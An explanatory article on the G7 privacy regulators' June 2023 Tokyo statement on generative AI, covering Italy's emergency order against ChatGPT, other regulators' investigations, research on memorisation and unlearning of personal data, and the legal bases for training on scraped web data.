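# The G7 data protection authorities' 2023 Tokyo statement on generative AI

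## What led the G7 privacy regulators to issue a statement on generative AI?

The privacy regulators of the G7 countries and the European Union adopted the Statement on Generative AI in Tokyo on 21 June 2023. In it, they set out where they thought chatbots, image generators and similar products could break privacy law, and said that existing law already applied to these products. The US company OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than seven months earlier. Since then, Italy had restricted ChatGPT's use of personal data for four weeks, Canada had opened an investigation, and Japan had sent OpenAI a formal notice.

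### Where personal data comes in

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large amount of existing material. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which repeatedly predicts what comes next from the text so far and adds it. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) identifies three places where personal data appears in such a system: the training data, people's conversations with the tool, and the content it generates.

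In May 2023, OpenAI described its training data to the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator. According to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that concluded the Garante's investigation, the company used publicly available internet text, licensed material, and content supplied by its users and hired trainers. OpenAI said it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data, avoided the dark web, and used software to remove personal details at a later stage of training. Even so, a crawl of the public web collects news reports and forum posts about people who have never used ChatGPT.

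People also type personal information about themselves, their colleagues and their patients into conversations with generative AI services. In June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned users about this in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023) ("On alerts concerning the use of generative AI services"). A service may use what a user types for further training, link it statistically with other information, and output it again, accurately or not. Because the model produces likely text, it can also write fluent falsehoods about a real person.

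Data protection law predates generative AI. Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person, and processing means anything an organisation does with it, including collecting it, storing it, training on it and publishing it. A data protection authority (DPA) is the public body that supervises such use. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the subject, an organisation may process personal data only if it has one of the legal bases in Article 6. These include consent, the need to perform a contract with the person, and legitimate interest, which requires no consent but obliges the organisation to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. People can also ask to see the data about them, have errors corrected or data erased, and in some cases object to the processing. These rules are easier to apply to a customer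 database than to a language model, which has no separate entry for each person that someone could open and correct.

### The Roundtable and its Tokyo meeting

The authorities behind the statement meet once a year as the Roundtable of G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities. Seven are national:

- Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC)
- France's Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)
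- Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI)
- Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante)
- Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC)
- the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)
- the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency that also handles privacy cases

The EU takes part through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where member states' authorities agree on common positions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions.

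The group was still new in 2023. The CNIL's *First G7 of Data Protection Authorities* (2021) dates its first meeting to 7 and 8 September 2021, by videoconference, with the ICO in the chair. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023) gives 2020 instead, but 2021 is more likely because the CNIL published its account nine days after the event and the UK held the G7 presidency that year. Artificial intelligence was already one of the seven topics at that first meeting. The authorities met in Bonn in 2022 and Tokyo in 2023, and the CNIL's *G7 2026* announces a Paris meeting for 23 to 26 June 2026.

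The Tokyo meeting of 20 and 21 June 2023 was not planned around generative AI. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2023) follows a three-part agenda that the PPC, whose chairperson Tanno Mieko presided over the meeting, had proposed a year earlier. The first part was "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese government idea from 2019 that personal data should move easily across borders as long as it has a high standard of protection. The second was emerging technologies, where the authorities also discussed facial recognition and techniques for analysing data without exposing the people in it. The third was enforcement cooperation, which had modest results: a standard form for requesting information from each other and a contact list.

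The separate statement on generative AI nonetheless drew much of the attention. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that held a public symposium with the regulators the next day, thought data flows were arguably no longer the main item. The G7's digital ministers had already called in April for AI rules that protect privacy and personal data, and the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima on 20 May, had recognised an immediate need to take stock of generative AI. The regulators also had a case of their own to discuss, Italy's enforcement action, which is the only one they single out in the statement.

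### Italy's emergency order

The events that led to the statement began with a software fault on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch stored user information over a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and the next, unrelated request picked it up. This usually produced an error, but when the data happened to be of the expected type, the user saw a stranger's details in place of their own.

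The same fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: names, email and payment addresses, and credit card type, expiry date and last four digits. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

Press reports of the breach led the Garante to open an inquiry on its own initiative. Ten days after the fault, on 30 March, its president issued an emergency order. Oddly, the breach does not appear in it. The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) refers only to media reports about how ChatGPT works, and rests on four other findings:

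- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so the company was processing inaccurate personal data.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, and younger children could therefore receive unsuitable answers.

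The Garante concluded from these that OpenAI had breached five articles of the GDPR. Article 5 sets out the general principles, including accuracy. Article 6 requires a legal basis, Article 8 deals with children's consent to online services, and Article 25 requires organisations to design data protection into their products. Article 13 covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects data directly from them, which fits ChatGPT's users better than it fits people whose names appeared in scraped text.

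The measure was an order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR that temporarily restricted processing while the investigation continued. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and covered the personal data of everyone in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT. The company had 20 days to report what it had done. Violating the order could lead to a fine under the GDPR and, under Italian law, between three months and two years in prison.

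OpenAI chose to switch ChatGPT off in Italy; the Garante had not ordered it to, although the press called the order a ban. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, report that the company blocked access from Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate. OpenAI seems to have had no other option at short notice, since a chatbot cannot hold a conversation with someone in Italy without processing that person's data. The block did not affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used for training.

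### The nine measures

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April offering a meeting, its managers spoke with the authority's board by video on 5 April, and in letters of 6 and 7 April the company asked the authority to withdraw the order. The board instead ratified the president's order on 8 April. On 11 April it adopted a second order, no. 114, which set terms for the service's return. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine measures. The right-hand column below gives OpenAI's replies, as the Garante recorded them in its 2024 decision.

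| | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling everyone whose data it used for training, users or not, how the processing works, the logic behind it and what their rights are | 30 April | New privacy policy and help pages on training |
| 2 | Give people in Italy, users or not, an online tool to object to the use of data that OpenAI had obtained from third parties | 30 April | A form for people in Europe, and an email address |
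| 3 | Give them a tool to have false personal data in ChatGPT's output corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | Still researching correction; people could use the same form or write |
| 4 | Show users the notice before they register, and show existing users the notice when they return | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and registration pages, and a window for existing users |
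| 5 | Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their data | 30 April | An opt-out form |
| 7 | Ask all users in Italy their age, and turn away those who say they are minors | 30 April | Blocked under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
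| 8 | Submit a plan for real age verification, to keep out under-13s and minors without parental consent | 31 May, with the system to start by 30 September | Listed options on 31 May; chose the verification company Yoti on 29 September |
| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | A newspaper interview, space in two newspapers, a web page and a proposed video |

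Measure 5 has had the most lasting effect. It told OpenAI to remove every reference to contract as a legal basis for training. The Garante did not explain why, but the reason is presumably that a company may rely on contract only for processing that it needs in order to deliver what it promised the customer. Answering a user's question requires the text of the question, but training the next model on that question does not help to answer it. OpenAI could still rely on consent or legitimate interest. Consent would have required each user's agreement before OpenAI trained on their chats, while legitimate interest allowed training unless a user objected. Measure 6, the tool for objecting, therefore applied only if OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, which it did.

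The Garante had not approved OpenAI's choice of legal basis. In its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority kept its power to examine whichever basis the company picked. Measure 5 also covered only users' data. The order gave people whose data OpenAI had scraped from the web a way to object, but it did not settle what legal basis could justify the scraping.

Measure 3 of the Garante's order required OpenAI to correct false statements, with erasure as the fallback. OpenAI answered that it could not correct them for the time being, so erasure became the default. Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, the Garante's vice-president, said at the Tokyo symposium that the company had enabled people to request deletion because "they say they are technically unable to correct errors". The Garante did not define what erasing a fact from a trained model would involve.

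OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had carried out the seven measures due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT came back to Italy the same day. In the Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023), the company's spokesperson used the phrase "addressed or clarified", which was accurate because OpenAI had not fully met the order. It still offered no way to correct inaccurate personal data, and its age check admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed, although the order called for excluding all minors. The Garante accepted this for the moment, welcomed the progress, and went on investigating. It had suspended the limitation without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it issued that ruling and a fine later.

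The Garante remained dissatisfied with OpenAI after the reopening. When OpenAI presented its information campaign on 15 May, the Garante objected strongly because the company had not agreed any of it with the authority beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. On 22 June, the day after the G7 statement, Cerrina Feroni described OpenAI's improvements to an audience in Tokyo. The same day, the Garante wrote to the company that its plans fell below expectations and were unlikely to reach the public. It also refused to let the campaign use its logo.

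### Had Italy overreacted?

Critics complained that the order was excessive and that Italy had acted without its European partners. Carlo Blengino put the case carefully in a message of 2 April, which Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list about internet law and policy. The president had acted alone, under a rule for matters too urgent to wait for the board to convene, and Blengino noted that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. He was right about the text. The four findings are reasons to act, but they do not explain why the president could not wait a few days for the four-member board to meet, when the service had already been open for four months. The board ratified the order nine days later, which fixed the procedural problem but did not supply the missing reasons.

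The complaint about European partners is weaker. Italy did move first, and the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) show the Italian authority updating the others on ChatGPT on 13 April, two weeks after the order, under "any other business". But the GDPR did not oblige it to wait. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so there was no lead authority and each country could act for itself.

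The Garante responded that it did not want to hamper the development of AI but that companies had to follow the EU's privacy rules, SecurityWeek reported. In Tokyo, Cerrina Feroni defended the action by repeating the risks: opaque data collection, doubtful legal grounds, no workable way for people to exercise their rights, and children exposed to unsuitable content. OpenAI's changes in April may be a better defence. Within 17 days of the second order, the company had rewritten its privacy notice and built forms for objections and deletion requests. It had taken none of these steps at launch, and it offered several of them well beyond Italy.

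### What the other authorities had begun

By June, most of the Roundtable's members had begun some kind of action. On the day of Italy's update, the EDPB (2023) announced a task force through which national authorities could cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement against OpenAI. According to a Japanese government overview, *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応* ("Responses of national data protection authorities to ChatGPT and similar services"), Spain opened an investigation that same day, and South Korea's authority was in touch with OpenAI to check for violations.

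Canada had started investigating ChatGPT earlier. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT* (2023), dated 4 April, cites a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent. On 25 May the privacy authorities of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the investigation. According to the Office's *OPC to investigate ChatGPT jointly with provincial privacy authorities* (2023), they would examine whether OpenAI had valid consent, whether it met its duties of openness, access, accuracy and accountability, and whether it collected only what it needed for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The investigation was still open when the G7 regulators met in Tokyo.

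Japan, the host, took milder action on 1 June, when the PPC sent OpenAI a notice under Article 147 of the country's personal information law. *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), by the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, classes the notice as administrative guidance. The PPC's main concern was sensitive information, which in Japanese law includes medical history and criminal records, and which a business may not acquire without consent except in listed cases. The PPC told OpenAI to try to keep such information out of the data it collected for training, and to reduce whatever got in as soon as possible after collection. If OpenAI still found some, it had to delete it or make the person unidentifiable before turning the data into a training dataset. It also had to comply when a person or the PPC asked it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site, unless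 it had good reason to refuse. The PPC also told OpenAI to inform both users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used personal information for.

Sakamaki (2023), in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, called the notice "only a slap on the hand", but counted Japan as the second country to take action against the company. Japan's response differed from Italy's partly for legal reasons. The PPC did not ask OpenAI in its notice for a legal basis for training on ordinary personal information, because the provisions it relied on require a business to announce its purpose and require consent only for sensitive data. Italy, Canada and Japan each raised a different legal question about the same product.

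The French and German authorities were also investigating ChatGPT, according to April 2023 press reports cited in the Japanese government overview. On 3 April, the ICO had published points for developers to consider, and on 15 June it announced that it would be checking on generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *UK and G7 Privacy Authorities Warn of Privacy Risks* (2023). Earlier in the year, the CNIL had set up an AI department whose staff included data and computer scientists.

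John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner, explained the regulators' urgency at the symposium on 22 June. He said they were keen not to miss this moment the way they had missed the building of the business models behind social media and online advertising.

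## What does the statement say, and does it bind anyone?

The Statement on Generative AI has seven numbered paragraphs on three pages. It does not bind anyone by itself. It contains no new duties, no deadlines and no finding that any company was in breach.

The first three paragraphs are brief. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities record their meeting, note growing concern that generative AI may harm privacy and other rights, and welcome the G7 digital ministers' declaration of April 2023. In paragraph 3, they state that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses", even while governments are still writing laws specific to AI. In June 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act and Canada was debating an AI bill. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, also said at the Tokyo symposium the next day that "AI is not a law-free zone," the Future of Privacy Forum reported.

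Paragraph 4 lists the eight areas of concern, and the words "including but not limited to" show that the list is not exhaustive. The regulators give each area a few lines and do not explain how a developer should deal with it. Those details have to come from national law and guidance.

### Legal authority

The regulators wrote "legal authority", a broader phrase than the GDPR's "legal basis", presumably because the signatories' laws differ. They single out the data of minors and children, and they apply the requirement to training data, conversations and generated content. A developer therefore needs legal authority for each of these three uses in each country. Authority to collect a news report does not necessarily cover generating new claims about the people in it.

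A company that scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people whose data it collects, and it usually cannot tell whether a child or an adult wrote a forum post. Data protection law also covers personal data from publicly accessible sources, as the ICO emphasised in questions for developers that Inside Privacy summarised. The legal grounds for training on such data vary between G7 countries.

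### Security

The regulators have in mind attacks that try to make a model reveal personal information from its training data, and attacks that try to get around privacy safeguards, such as a rule against a chatbot giving out private addresses.

A model can reveal training data because of how it learns. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the training text more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, because many documents share them. But the digits of a phone number don't follow from any pattern, so the model can predict them well only by retaining them in some form. It may then output the number when given a context similar to the original.

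Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. They checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from that data by hand, then tested whether the models would complete them from the preceding text. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses most often, almost 20% of them in the largest model, and phone numbers only rarely.

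Some of these hits may be guesses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on other models in 32 languages, with the results sorted by how much of the answer the prompt already contained. A model that sees a person's name can often work out the email address, and many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts that already included most of the digits, for example in a fax number. On prompts without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero. The 13.6% therefore probably overstates how much Pythia had memorised. Whether the model remembered or guessed makes little difference to the person whose address comes out, but it matters to the developer, because deleting an address from the training data does not prevent a guess.

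A developer would have to filter personal data out before training and test the finished model for leaks. Filtering is difficult because the more accurate tools are too slow for datasets of this size. Developers who filter at all therefore tend to use rules that look for patterns, which can mistake a ten-digit part number for a phone number. The improved rules that Subramani and colleagues wrote flagged about 1.28 million possible North American phone numbers in Pythia's training data, of which they estimated that only 278,000 were real. Pattern rules also miss personal information that has no fixed format, such as a sentence about someone's divorce.

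### Accuracy and fairness

The regulators want developers to keep generated personal information "accurate, complete and up-to-date" and to prevent it from causing discrimination or other harm that is unlawful or unjustifiable. Read literally, the accuracy requirement is stricter than the test that some signatories apply at home. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) assessed whether the company had taken reasonable steps to make the information as accurate as its purpose required, but the G7 regulators included neither qualification.

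Language models are poorly suited to giving accurate information about people. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said at the symposium, "These programs are not an encyclopedia; they are just meant to be fluent". Their output can also be out of date. If training ended between a man's arrest and his acquittal, the model has learned only about the arrest. A developer can check answers about famous people against reference works, but it has no list of correct facts about everyone else, and compiling one would conflict with the regulators' wish to limit data collection.

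Unfair effects are also hard to spot in a single answer. If a tool recommends lower salaries to women, each recommendation may look reasonable, and the difference appears only when someone compares many of them.

### Transparency and documentation

On transparency, the regulators ask for "openness and explainability", especially where a tool makes or helps make decisions about individuals. Openness means telling people what data the company collects and what it does with them. According to the ICO's questions, a developer must publish this information and also tell people directly, unless that would take disproportionate effort, as it usually would for a scraped dataset. The notice must also be specific. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* criticises OpenAI for not clearly explaining that "publicly accessible sources" could include social media and discussion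 forums.

Explainability is harder to achieve. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, and one of them asks why she came last. The developer can describe how the model works in general but usually cannot trace her ranking through billions of weights to a reason she could dispute. If the employer asks the chatbot to explain the ranking, it will generate a plausible answer that may not match the calculation that produced the ranking.

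The regulators list technical documentation separately. They want records from the whole life of a product, so that someone can assess whether it complies with privacy law. A developer would have to record where each dataset came from, what it filtered out, which model it trained on the filtered data and how it tested that model. A company that kept no such records in 2020 may be unable to reconstruct them. Subramani and colleagues note that many training datasets have no documentation of the personal information in them.

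### Rights over data in a trained model

The regulators name four rights: to access personal information, to have errors in it corrected, to have it erased, and to refuse solely automated decisions that have significant effects. An organisation can respect a refusal by having a person make the decision. The other three rights are harder to fulfil because the organisation must be able to find the data.

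Unlike a customer database, a language model has no separate entry for each person. Training on one document slightly changes a great many weights, which also store what the model learned from other documents. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Right Tool for the Job* that developers generally cannot selectively remove data that a model has absorbed.

A developer can easily delete a document from its stored training data, but this does not change the models it has already trained. A model may keep giving out personal information after the person has withdrawn it from the web, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Retraining without the document would remove its influence, but for a large model this takes weeks and costs millions of dollars, according to *Unlearning Imperative* (2025). Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links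 from its search results, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). If chatbots drew even a small fraction of that number, no company could retrain for each request. It could apply the requests when it trains its next model, but people would have to wait until then.

Researchers have developed less computationally demanding methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust an existing model to remove the influence of particular data. These methods cannot yet guarantee removal. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), tests can show that the model behaves differently, but not that the information is unrecoverable. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on the overuse of the term, argues that many methods called unlearning typically restrict a model's output rather than attempt deletion. A filter that blocks answers about a named person also restricts output. That may be all the person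 wanted, but the filter does not erase anything from the model.

False statements are an even harder case. Bellemans and colleagues observe that when a model invents personal data, there is no record for anyone to access, correct or erase. The model generates the claim again each time, perhaps in different words.

The data protection authorities of Denmark and the German state of Hamburg, which are outside the Roundtable, argued that a language model's weights hold statistical relationships between fragments of text, not personal data. On that view, a person could demand changes to the training data or the output, but not to the model.

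### Responsibility along the supply chain

The regulators ask for "appropriate levels of responsibility" among the companies in the AI supply chain, especially where one model builds on another. If a clinic runs its chatbot on another company's model, for example, the clinic controls the instructions and the patient data it adds, while the developer controls the weights and the original training data. Neither can answer a patient's erasure request alone. They would have to agree in advance who informs people, who handles complaints and who tests for leaks.

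Further training can also create risks that the original model did not have. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compares Me-LLaMA, a medical model, with Llama 2, the general model it was built from, on a collection of hospital records. Me-LLaMA reproduced stretches of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in 15.32% of cases, against 0.10% for Llama 2, so the developer of Llama 2 could have tested it thoroughly and found almost nothing. Removing repeated entries before the further training may not solve the problem, since *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a piece of personal data appears is a poor guide to whether a model memorises it.

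### Limits on collection

Finally, the regulators want developers to collect only the personal data necessary "to fulfil the specified task". That is easy to apply to a shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel, but a general-purpose chatbot has no specified task in that sense, because its developer wants it to answer almost any question and nearly any document might help. A developer would have to define the purpose more narrowly, or show why it needs personal data to teach a model language, and leave out sources that are rich in such data but add little else. Canadian regulators later found that OpenAI had collected too much personal data, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*.

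### A false claim about someone who never used a chatbot

In one widely reported case, ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. A less prominent person would have fewer ways to respond. For example, a nurse who has never used a chatbot might hear from a patient that one described her as having lost her licence for stealing drugs.

Her complaint falls most clearly under accuracy, but the company probably learns of the error only when she writes. She can also ask what legal authority it has to process her data. The company cannot rely on its terms of service, since she never accepted them. She also hasn't seen the privacy notice that users see when they register, so transparency helps her only if the company publishes a notice for non-users.

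Good documentation might explain the error. Perhaps the training data included a newspaper report of her testimony against a colleague, and the model misidentified her as the thief. If the company kept no records, it cannot tell whether it ever had her name. The security measures are irrelevant in either case, because nobody extracted a secret.

When she asks for access, the company may find the newspaper report but no entry for the theft. It cannot edit the claim directly. It can delete the report from its next training dataset and block answers about her name, but the block would also stop true statements about her and anyone who shares the name. Stricter limits on collection might have kept the report out, although a model can also invent a story about a name that a user types in.

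If the chatbot belongs to a recruitment agency that rents the model from a developer, she also has to find out whether to write to the agency or the developer. If the agency's software rejects her application because of the chatbot's answer, she may have a right to refuse a decision that no human made. So six or seven of the eight concerns apply to her, but the regulators do not guarantee her a correction.

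### How the text differs from Italy's orders

Italy's Garante had limited one company's processing of personal data, and the company had then switched off its own product. In paragraph 5, the regulators describe this too broadly, writing that the Garante "had temporarily suspended the services that use generative AI in Italy". The table compares the statement with the Garante's order of 30 March 2023 and the conditions it set on 11 April.

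| | Italy's orders | G7 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | OpenAI, as operator of ChatGPT | Developers and providers in general; no mention of OpenAI or ChatGPT |
| Breach of the law | Five articles of the GDPR, pending the full investigation | A "possible violation" in Italy; no finding by the group |
| Permission to train | Consent or legitimate interest for users' data, not contract | Legal authority is a concern; no ground preferred |
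| False output | Correction, or erasure if correction is impossible | Rectification and erasure, with no order of preference |
| Right to object | Online tools for users and non-users | Absent |
| Children | Age gate, then age verification | Special concern about their data; no age checks |
| Automated decisions | Absent | Right to refuse them if they have significant effects |
| Penalty | Fines, and possible prison for violating the limitation | None |

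The regulators may have left out OpenAI's name because several of them were still investigating it. Their reason for leaving out the right to object, which had been central to Italy's conditions, is less clear. The statement includes the right to refuse solely automated decisions, which comes from the GDPR and has no general equivalent in US federal or Japanese law, so the regulators did not keep only the rights that all their laws share. People in Europe still have the right to object, but a developer who used the statement as a checklist would miss two of the changes that OpenAI had to make to reopen in Italy.

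Paragraph 5 also lists work the authorities were already doing, including investigations, a task force, guidance, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision.

### What developers and regulators should do next

In paragraph 6, the authorities ask developers and providers to follow "Privacy by Design", which means considering privacy from the first plans for a product onwards. They also ask them to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of what could go wrong for the people concerned and how the company will prevent it. The UK already requires this assessment for generative AI, and the ICO expects developers to complete it before they process any personal data. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities issue a joint statement* (2023), Commissioner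 Philippe Dufresne argued that contact between companies and regulators at the design stage could reduce or even eliminate some of the risks.

Developers should also make sure that deployers, the organisations that use their systems, can meet their own obligations. For the clinic, this might mean a description of the training data, a way to delete patients' conversations and a contact for correction requests. A deployer cannot get most of this without the developer's help.

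The regulators agree in paragraph 7 to continue their discussions in two working groups, on emerging technologies and on enforcement cooperation. At the same meeting they adopted an action plan for 2023/24, in which the items on generative AI are vaguer than the rest. They promised a reference document on anonymisation terminology and a health-data case study on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). For generative AI they promised to collaborate, to contribute to discussions elsewhere and to "explore how best to protect privacy". They named no specific output for this work, and the only date was a general review of the plan at the 2024 Roundtable in Italy.

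### "Must comply"

The strongest wording is also in paragraph 6, where developers and providers "must comply with the existing laws". Elsewhere in the paragraph the regulators write "should". The word "must" adds no obligation here, because companies already have to obey the law. The same sentence requires developers to adhere to "applicable" international principles such as data minimisation and purpose specification. The word "applicable" matters because in 2023 the United States had no general federal privacy law that imposed all of these principles, and signing a joint statement could not give the FTC new powers. In their communiqué of the same day, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities went slightly further and wrote that developers and users of AI need to "demonstrate compliance", which makes them responsible for proving it.

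Some commentary overstates the statement. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the commissioners were concerned that processing "lacks legal authority during all three relevant stages", meaning training, use and output. The regulators wrote only that legal authority is an area where risks "may arise". This matters because Italy's regulator had found in March that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for training, and the other signatories did not adopt that finding. They left open whether a developer could have legal authority, and for which data.

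The statement still has some practical value for a regulator. After June 2023, a company operating in a G7 country could hardly claim not to know about these concerns, and a regulator could cite the text to show that other G7 authorities shared its view. But to fine the company or order it to stop, the regulator would have to prove a breach of its own country's law.

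## What legal authority allows personal data to be used for training?

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities listed legal authority first among their eight concerns but did not define it. No single definition would have fitted the laws of all their jurisdictions. A developer that scrapes a public web page needs one of six listed legal grounds in France, usually consent in Canada, and an announced purpose in Japan. In the United States, it may need no permission under federal law.

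### How the signatories' laws differ

The GDPR's six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. For a private company that trains on scraped pages, only legitimate interest is realistic. The company has no contract with the people on those pages and cannot ask them all for consent. No law requires it to train a model, and training isn't needed to protect anyone's life. In April 2023, Italy's Garante similarly limited OpenAI to consent or legitimate interest for training on users' chats. Article 9 separately prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless one of its own exceptions applies.

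The UK kept this list in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2025 Parliament added "recognised legitimate interests", which an organisation can rely on without weighing its interest against people's rights. They cover purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, so they do not help a company that trains a commercial chatbot.

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law generally requires consent, and even with consent a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The law makes an exception for publicly available information, but a regulation limits this to telephone and professional directories, public registries, court records and, if the person supplied the information, publications such as newspapers. The exception does not cover social media posts. Canadian regulators relied on this limit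 in 2021 against Clearview AI, a US company that had scraped billions of photographs of faces, and they later applied the consent rule to OpenAI. The narrow list is in dispute because an Alberta court ruled in May 2025 that a similar list in that province unjustifiably restricted freedom of expression.

Under Japan's rules, which the PPC applied to OpenAI in June 2023, a business must announce its purpose for using ordinary personal information and needs consent only for sensitive information. Developing AI can be the announced purpose. Some sensitive information is exempt from the consent requirement, such as information that the person or a news organisation has already made public. A business also generally needs consent before it passes a database of personal data to another company.

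The FTC has no general privacy statute to enforce, so it relies on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and made the company delete the models it had built with their photos. Deception claims help customers whom a company has misled, but they are harder to apply to scraping, because a developer that scrapes a blog has usually promised the blogger nothing.

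| | Ordinary personal data on a public page | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | Legitimate interest, if the developer passes a three-step test | Prohibited without a separate exception |
| Canada | Consent, unless the source is on a short list | Usually express consent |
| Japan | A specified and announced purpose | Consent, with exceptions for some published information |
| US (federal) | No permission needed, but no unfair or deceptive practices | The same, plus special laws, such as one on children under 13 |

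The breadth of the phrase "legal authority" presumably reflects these differences: the FTC's statute, for example, contains nothing like a GDPR legal basis.

### The legitimate-interest test, applied to scraping

For the EU members of the Roundtable, the question is whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest. National authorities had no common position on this in September 2024, when the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for one. That December, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which offers guidance for regulators and contains no finding about any company.

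Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on three websites: a local newspaper, a football forum and a forum for people with arthritis. The developer has a legal basis only if it passes each of three steps.

A **legitimate interest** must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example, so this step is easy to meet. A developer could still fail it if the scraping breaks another law, such as copyright.

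**Necessity.** The developer has to show that scraping serves this purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. Using personal data is not necessary if a model trained without it would do. A developer can reasonably reply that ordinary writing is full of references to people, so a model cannot learn from it without using personal data. But that argument is stronger for newspapers and football forums than for an arthritis forum, and it does not justify training on people's real phone numbers. The UK's ICO concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest was the only workable basis for training on scraped data. It also said developers must show why they need to scrape, since publishers can collect data openly and license it.

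**Balancing.** Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. Regulators look at how private the data is, how much there is, whether it concerns children, how its use could affect people, and whether they could reasonably have expected that use. A councillor quoted in the newspaper has weak grounds to object, a football fan who once mentioned his divorce under a nickname has stronger ones, and the patients have the strongest.

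If the balance tips against the developer, it can add safeguards, but only measures beyond what the law already requires count. The EDPB suggests several for training:

- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, which suits language models because they rarely need the real ones
- leaving out sites on sensitive subjects, and sites whose robots.txt file (instructions for automated crawlers) refuses scraping
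- waiting for a period between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to act
- letting anyone opt out without giving a reason

France's CNIL is stricter on some of these points. In guidance published in June 2025, it accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interest for scraping, but said they must define in advance what they will collect, delete irrelevant data once they identify it, and avoid sites that clearly object through robots.txt or similar means. The EDPB lists respect for robots.txt only as a possible safeguard.

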